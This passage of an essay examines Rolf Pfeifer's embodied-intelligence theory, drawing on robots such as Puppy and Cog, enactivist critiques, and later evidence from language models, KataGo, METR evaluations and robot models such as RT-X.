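Brooks believed that his robot Genghis coped with rough ground because its control was distributed, though he imagined the centrally controlled alternative rather than testing it. Puppy, a four-legged robot from Pfeifer's laboratory, has a controller that only swings the legs back and forth. Its springs, flexible metal spine and slightly slippery aluminium feet let it settle into a running rhythm after a few steps. When the researchers put rubber pads on the feet for more grip, Puppy tended to fall over. The controller had not changed, so even a good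 description of its organisation could not explain the falls.

Pfeifer also used Puppy to propose how symbols might develop in a physical agent. Brooks had written that the need for traditional symbols "soon fades entirely" once a system is physically grounded, but Pfeifer wanted to get back to something like them. Puppy's gaits are attractor states, patterns of movement that a system returns to after a small disturbance. A larger disturbance can push Puppy into a different gait. So although its body moves continuously, it has a limited number of distinct gaits, and Pfeifer and Bongard suggest that these could form the basis of low-level symbols. Nobody would have to connect these symbols to the world afterwards, because they would already be states of a body interacting with it.

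They describe their chapter on this subject as "in many ways speculative", and the proposal leaves most of the problem unsolved. Symbols in classical AI can stand for absent things and combine by rule into larger structures. Being distinct from other gaits does not by itself make a gait stand for anything.

Brooks has sometimes used "embodied" more broadly than Pfeifer does. His essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, written in 2011, discusses Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. Turing imagined a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels, controlled remotely by a very large computer. He called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine but thought it too slow and impractical. He recommended starting with games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, which a machine could attempt more or less without a body. Turing therefore gives Pfeifer limited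 support, since he considered a body the surer route but not the only one.

Brooks says that Turing's robot closely resembles modern laboratory robots whose "brains" sit in racks of computers elsewhere. In his 2017 lecture, Pfeifer criticised this complete separation of hardware and software because it ignores shape and materials. Brooks also praises Turing's idea of "cultural search", in which people learn mostly from the culture around them, and says he has based his own work on embodiment and cultural search. In a later introduction to the essay, he says that "Embodied AI" is now popular and that he has spent his career working on it.

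### Movement comes into perception

Pfeifer's account of perception owes more to psychology and philosophy than to Brooks. He took the term "sensory-motor coordination" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1896 that perception begins with an act such as looking, rather than with a stimulus that the mind then processes into an action. In Dewey's account, the movements of the body, head and eyes determine the quality of what a person experiences, so movement is in a certain sense primary. Pfeifer and Bongard amend this to say that movement and sensation depend on each other, and that asking which is primary is like asking whether the chicken or the egg came first.

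They also offer a reason they think Dewey lacked. Grasping an object produces matching sensations in hand and eye, which are easier to process than unrelated signals and let a learner associate how the object looks with how it feels.

The engineer Giorgio Metta used a related idea on Brooks's robot Cog. Picking out an object on a cluttered table is difficult for a vision program, so Metta had Cog poke at things while a program looked only for motion. At first it found only the moving arm. When the hand pushed an object, the moving area suddenly grew, and the added part was the object. This made the visual problem much easier, although Cog poked only because Metta had programmed it to.

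In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë developed a similar account of vision. They used the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the lawful relations between movements and the sensory changes they produce. When someone moves their head from side to side, for example, nearby objects shift across the visual field more than distant ones. They saw perceiving as a skill that draws on a practical grasp of these relations. In 2017 Pfeifer adopted the idea in place of the sequence of input, processing and output, at least for human intelligence. He stressed that the relations depend on the kind and placement of the sensors and on the body's materials, as well as on the action and the environment.

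This is close to enactivism in its emphasis on action, and people often call Noë's theory enactive. Pfeifer changed the account of where sensory information comes from, but he still described sensory stimulation as raw material for the brain's information processing.

### Enaction and self-production

Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced enaction in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a living being's activity brings forth a world that has meaning for it, and they rejected the idea that a mind represents a ready-made world.

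The biological basis for this came from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept Humberto Maturana and Varela developed in the 1970s. The standard example is a cell, whose chemical reactions produce a membrane that keeps together the chemicals the reactions need. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, explains how later enactivists built on this. They define an autonomous agent as a precarious network of processes that produces itself and thereby constitutes its own identity. It is precarious because it will cease to exist unless it keeps going. Some things in its surroundings help it continue and others threaten it, so the surroundings have a meaning for the agent that no observer has to supply. Enactivists call this sense-making.

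Varela, Thompson and Rosch called Brooks's robotics a "fully enactive approach to AI". Froese thinks this was a slight overstatement, since Brooks's robots do not produce or maintain themselves.

The links between Varela and Pfeifer are weaker. In 2017, Pfeifer named Dewey, the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and several scientists as inspirations for his account of sensory-motor interaction, but not Varela. He did co-edit the volume marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, for which Froese wrote his paper. That gave enactivist criticism a place in the discussion, but it doesn't show that Pfeifer accepted it.

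### Does a robot have anything at stake?

Pfeifer claimed that symbol grounding "is really not an issue" for a robot with sensory-motor coordination, because everything the robot does is grounded in that coordination. Froese and Ziemke (2009) disagree in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They use Pfeifer's design principles to represent embodied AI as a whole, and present their argument as an extension of that approach rather than an attack on him in particular.

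Froese and Ziemke accept that an agent needs a closed loop in which its actions change what it senses, but they argue that such a loop is not sufficient for meaning. A thermostat switches the heating on or off and senses the result, yet the target temperature matters only to the people in the house. A target-seeking torpedo also behaves as if it had a goal. They see no difference in principle when a robot has more sensors and a more complicated path from them to its motors. An observer can say that the robot wants something, but the goal is still the designer's. This objection applies Pfeifer's own frame-of-reference distinction to his robots, because he had warned against mistaking an observer's description for what is inside the agent.

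Adding motivations to the program does not help, in their view. They discuss a robot by Domenico Parisi with two extra inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affected its behaviour, but only the designer's labels connected them with food or drink. Froese argues similarly that artificial evolution still depends on a designer, because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as an individual for selection. In Nolfi's experiment, for instance, staying near the cylinder was Nolfi's own criterion of success, and nothing happened to a robot's body if it wandered off.

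Froese and Ziemke conclude that a robot would need two further properties. One is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system produces and maintains itself as a distinct individual. The other is adaptivity, the ability to regulate its activity in relation to the conditions under which it can survive. They connect this with Brooks, who wondered in 1997 whether everyone in the field had missed "some organizing principle of biological systems".

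Pfeifer comes closest to meeting the enactivist demand when he requires a complete agent to be self-sufficient. His model is the Fungus Eater, an imaginary robot that has to keep itself supplied with energy while it collects ore. Such a robot has more at stake than a thermostat, since a bad decision can leave it unable to move. But running out of energy does not destroy it. Attila, the planned successor to Genghis, was to walk for about 30 minutes and then recharge from solar cells for about four and a half hours. A mammal whose metabolism stopped for that long would be dead, whereas Attila's metal legs would remain intact even if it never recharged. Self-sufficiency therefore meets only part of the enactivist demand, because the robot does not make or repair its own body.

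Pfeifer's value principle concerns what makes one action better for an agent than another. He and Bongard count the whole set of design decisions as the robot's value system, but they locate the value itself in the designer's mind, not the robot's. They thereby concede the enactivists' main point. They also admit that why an agent should learn anything at all is largely unresolved.

Pfeifer and Bongard could give a different reply by questioning how far people's own goals explain their behaviour. They cite an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one hole and then, in full view, puts it in another. Babies aged seven to twelve months usually reach for the first hole again. The psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues found that the mistake disappeared when they changed the baby's posture or attached weights to its arms. The mistake looked like a faulty decision, but it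 seemed to depend on the physical dynamics of reaching. Pfeifer and Bongard suggest that goals may often be explanations people give afterwards, not causes of what they do. The experiment supports this for the choice of hole, but it does not show that the baby has no interest in the toy, and enactivists say a robot lacks this interest.

The enactivists also leave a gap between staying alive and having a purpose. *Living systems* argues that the dynamic relation between an organism and its environment does not justify their use of purposive concepts. A bacterium will cease to exist if it stops producing its membrane, but showing that this matters to the bacterium takes a further argument. Froese does not expect experiments to settle such disputes, because researchers interpret the results according to assumptions they already hold. He also recommends disciplined study of lived experience.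 This differs greatly from Pfeifer's method of understanding by building, and it makes the objection difficult to test on a robot.

Froese and Ziemke also say that the missing perspective may not matter for engineering. A robot with no concerns of its own might still perform well, so their objection doesn't establish a clear limit on what machines can do. It also doesn't give Pfeifer an extra argument against disembodied software, because on their view his robots lack that perspective too.

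## Does his argument rule out human-level intelligence in software?

Pfeifer's argument rules out human-level intelligence in software only by definition, since he ascribes intelligence only to embodied agents. A program could do all the desk work of a lawyer or a physicist and still not count as intelligent under his definition. The definition doesn't predict what software will be able to do, but Pfeifer also made forecasts about that, which people can check.

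Pfeifer and Bongard's second description of intelligence leaves more room for software. They say an intelligent agent obeys physical and social constraints and uses them to act in many different ways. An agent that only plays chess therefore seems less intelligent than one that can also pour a beer and give a lecture. AlphaGo does badly by this standard because it only plays Go. A language model can't pour a beer either, but it does much better because it can write a program, translate a letter and explain a contract.

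### What the 2006 book predicted

Some of the book's remarks about software describe the technology of the time. Pfeifer and Bongard wrote that no general-purpose language system performed even remotely like a person in everyday conversation, which was true in 2006. But they blamed the failure on a lack of interaction with the world, which makes the remark a forecast as well, since neither more text nor a faster computer would supply that interaction.

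Their main example is the word "drinking", which brings to mind thirst, beer, the feeling of liquid running down the throat, and the annoyance of spilling wine on a new suit. They thought everyday language rests on this kind of common sense, which people acquire through their bodies, so they were sceptical of plans to teach machines through text. Doug Lenat, who started the CYC project, predicted in 1991 that his software would be learning by reading by the mid-1990s, but it was not. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, nevertheless awarded two researchers $400,000 to try to build a machine that learned only from text.

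This argument conflates two claims. The first is that common sense does not consist of statements, so nobody can write it down as a set of rules. The second is that acquiring common sense requires a body. CYC had no body and stored its knowledge only as statements, so its failure could not show which of these limitations mattered. A language model separates the two claims because it learns from text, without a body, but does not store what it learns as a list of statements.

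Pfeifer and Bongard are more cautious about mathematics. Following Lakoff and Núñez, they write that the body "seems" to be required even for mathematical thinking. Near the end of the book, they find it hard to imagine how an individual could develop abstract thought without a body to supply the stimulation. They strongly suspect that sensory-motor coordination is the foundation of higher cognition, but add that this remains to be proved.

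They were more certain that Kurzweil was wrong, and wrote that forecasts of AI like his, which extrapolate from the growth of computing power, were "fundamentally flawed". They had some reason for suspicion, since Herbert Simon had wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines could do any human mental work by 1985. But they were more willing than many critics to call computers creative. They cited antennas that an evolutionary program had designed for NASA, and wanted to dismiss the "myth" that a computer is a mere number cruncher.

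### How the predictions fared

The prediction about everyday language has failed. Language models hold ordinary conversations, which they learned to do mostly from text. A model can explain why someone is upset about wine on a new suit and what might get the stain out, even though it has never worn a suit. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then judge which was the person. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character.

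In mathematics, AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The problems are new each year and require full proofs. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the contest's coordinators graded them.

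Lakoff and Núñez could still be right that human mathematics began with bodily metaphors, but a system without a body can evidently use the resulting concepts to solve unfamiliar problems. Pfeifer and Bongard could answer that such a system does not think mathematically, whatever it proves. That would turn their claim back into a definition. It would also be hard to reconcile with their book, in which they list theorem proving among the successes of classical AI and defend the creativity of computers.

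Their objection to Kurzweil has held up better as an explanation than as a forecast. Computing power alone did not produce language models. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, attribute the progress in language and vision to large collections of text and images, and to the suitability of passive learning for tasks such as predicting the next word. Kurzweil's account did leave out too much, but the missing factors were data and a suitable way of learning from them, not a body.

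None of this means that software has reached human level at every kind of task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's results since then show a rise from a few seconds for models from 2019 to several hours for later ones, mostly on software tasks that a program can mark. Results have been weaker where a person has to judge the work. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 programming tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of the work that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use without changes. Common faults were inadequate testing and poor documentation.

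These failures may come from how models are trained. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a program can mark its answers, and the quality of documentation is much harder to mark automatically. Someone sympathetic to Pfeifer might instead attribute the failures to a lack of judgement that comes from never having acted in the world, but programmers do the same work at a computer, and the training explanation is simpler. If it is correct, better ways of judging the work should reduce the failures, while giving the model a robot arm should make no difference.

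### AlphaGo and the smaller board

By the time of Pfeifer's 2017 lecture, deep learning was already succeeding at image recognition and Go. He stressed how much data such networks need rather than revising his forecasts, and quoted John Launchbury of DARPA, who called them "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". He also distinguished performance, which is how well a system does on a given task, from competence, the wider ability that people assume lies behind it. His question about AlphaGo and a slightly smaller board illustrated this distinction, since a person who plays brilliant Go on the usual board could obviously cope.

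Later programs resolved the question about board size. David Wu's KataGo, which he described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), uses a single network for boards of many sizes. It learned by playing against itself, without a body. A defender of Pfeifer can fairly point out that KataGo practised on the smaller boards, whereas a person would need no practice on them.

Research on KataGo also gave unexpected support to the wider worry about competence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to find KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Its most effective strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until too late, and human players who learned the strategy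 also beat it. Its superhuman performance therefore hid a gap that nobody would expect in a human player of that strength. It is less clear that a body would have closed the gap, because human experts see the danger by understanding how stones are captured, which is knowledge about a board game with exact rules.

### Learning from people who have bodies

Pfeifer seems to have published no assessment of large language models, so applying his argument to them is an inference. The closest thing in his own work is his 1996 analysis of NETtalk, which traced the network's "emergent" distinction between vowels and consonants to the linguists who had coded its training data. The same can be said of language models on a far larger scale, since people with bodies wrote the text, chose what was worth describing and supplied the words for it. Hoffmann and Patni make a similar point, calling the knowledge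 in such models disembodied, or at most indirectly and shallowly embodied in a human-like way.

This explains well where the models' abilities come from, but it does not limit those abilities much, because the text exists and anyone can train on it. *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT about meaning, accepts that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects words to things in the world. It suggests that some of their coherence may come from constraints inherent in human language that show up at large scale. People also learn a good deal from language. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that a person can acquire new concepts from language alone as well as by seeing or grasping.

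A body may still make learning far more efficient. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child learns language from a tiny fraction of that, perhaps because it can see and handle what the words refer to. If so, embodiment is a real advantage, but developers have been able to make up for its absence with more text.

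Xu and colleagues also tested how closely models' concepts match human ones. They took 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate them under the same instructions. Seven scales measured properties such as how pleasant a word is or how easily it calls up an image. The other eleven measured how far people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body. They averaged four rounds of ratings from each model and correlated these averages with the human ones, where 1 would mean the same ranking of words. The table gives the median correlation for each group of scales.

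| Model | Seven non-sensorimotor scales | Eleven sensory and motor scales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The models did worse where Pfeifer would expect. However, GPT-4 had improved most on the scales most closely related to vision, and its correlation on the visual scale was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues connect this with GPT-4's training on images, though they acknowledge that OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed. If they are right, GPT-4 gained from pictures much of what Pfeifer thinks comes from having a body. On touch, taste and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 already agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. It did not reach that level on hearing, smell and most other bodily actions.

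A rating task also doesn't show how a system arrives at its answer. Someone who has never skied can judge correctly that skiing involves the legs. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a recent finding that further training on some of the human ratings substantively improves models' performance, so models can close part of the gap without any bodily experience.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal association. A person might connect "art" with a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. For each category, the researchers also compared which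 nouns drew that kind of answer from people and from models. The best model's average correlation with people was only 0.37, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97.

The human answers in this experiment came from a German study, so translation may explain some of the difference. But in a second experiment, with 236 abstract words from another study, the best models scored 0.33 and people scored 0.91. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 stated dimensions, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. The models could identify the bodily and emotional side of a concept when asked about it, but their answers did not otherwise include it the way people's do.

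This is the best evidence that models without bodies have different concepts from ours, as Pfeifer's theory would lead us to expect. But in the same study, larger and generally more capable models did not resemble people more reliably than smaller ones on the free lists. This counts against his forecasts, because it means that models have become much better at their tasks without acquiring more human-like associations, which suggests that most of those tasks do not depend on such associations.

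In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. Such a being might reason about mathematics, for example, even if it could form no idea of what red looks like. His argument concerns what is possible in principle, so it is compatible with Pfeifer and Bongard's account of how human thought develops, but it undercuts their step from that account to the claim that any kind of intelligence requires a body. Pfeifer prefers building things to thought experiments and might well be unmoved by this one, but a program that writes correct proofs should be a more serious objection for him.

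### Are today's robots embodied in his sense?

Some researchers still expect general intelligence to need a body. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) proposes embodied AI, in contrast to language models, as the next fundamental step towards it. By then engineers were already connecting language models to robots, with better results than Pfeifer's 2017 lecture would suggest. He said then that full-featured humanoids were not "anywhere in sight", and planned a robot bartender that would move on tracks between bottles in fixed positions. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

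Such robots have bodies, but they owe little to Pfeifer's principles. Hoffmann and Patni compared systems built between 2022 and 2024 with a checklist drawn from his books, and called them "weakly embodied". RT-X, a typical example, receives recent camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the orange fruit". It outputs three numbers for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far to open it, and updates them three to ten times a second. Neither its inputs nor its outputs include the arm's joints or the forces on the gripper, so the network cannot exploit a springy joint or a soft fingertip. Hoffmann elsewhere calls the treatment of the body in this kind of model "very shallow".

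The shallowness has a practical use, which is that it helps robots with different bodies share training data. The project behind RT-X pooled data from 22 kinds of robot, and RT-X performed better when trained on several of them. Pfeifer's theory implies that different bodies need different brains, so this should not work. Hoffmann and Patni reply that it works because the designers have hidden nearly everything that distinguishes one body from another. They expect a shared network to help each robot less as it takes in more of the robots' differences. That is plausible for running or handling cloth, but a simple gripper and a good deal of general knowledge seem to be enough for much of the work of tidying a kitchen at moderate speed.

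Usually a person steers these robots by remote control and the network learns from the recordings. Hoffmann and Patni compare this with an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised kittens in darkness and then put them in a lit apparatus in pairs. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around on a trolley, so that both received similar visual stimulation. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked placed their paws correctly by sight, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at approaching objects.

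The kitten experiment compared learning by moving with learning from another's movements, which Pfeifer's own robot experiments did not do, and its result favours him. It applies less clearly to machines, because the passive kitten had no access to the other's motor commands, whereas a recording can include them as well as the images, as Hoffmann and Patni point out. The experiment is still a good reason to let robots practise for themselves, which Hoffmann and Patni recommend, often with much of the practice in simulation. But all three tests measured how well sight guided movement, so the experiment has no obvious bearing on whether a program must move in order to reason about law or physics.

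Pfeifer does not appear to have argued that the limits of robots keep software from doing serious harm, though those limits would matter for safety if they did. His recorded worries are about people and companies. In a profile for the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung*, Luchetta (2014) wrote that Pfeifer was not afraid of technological progress and would buy a self-driving car at once, but that he feared the surveillance state and the growing power of Google, which had recently bought several robotics firms, a development he called very frightening. Neither fear depends on whether a machine is intelligent in Pfeifer's sense, since a program that persuades voters or breaks into a bank's computers does the same damage either way.
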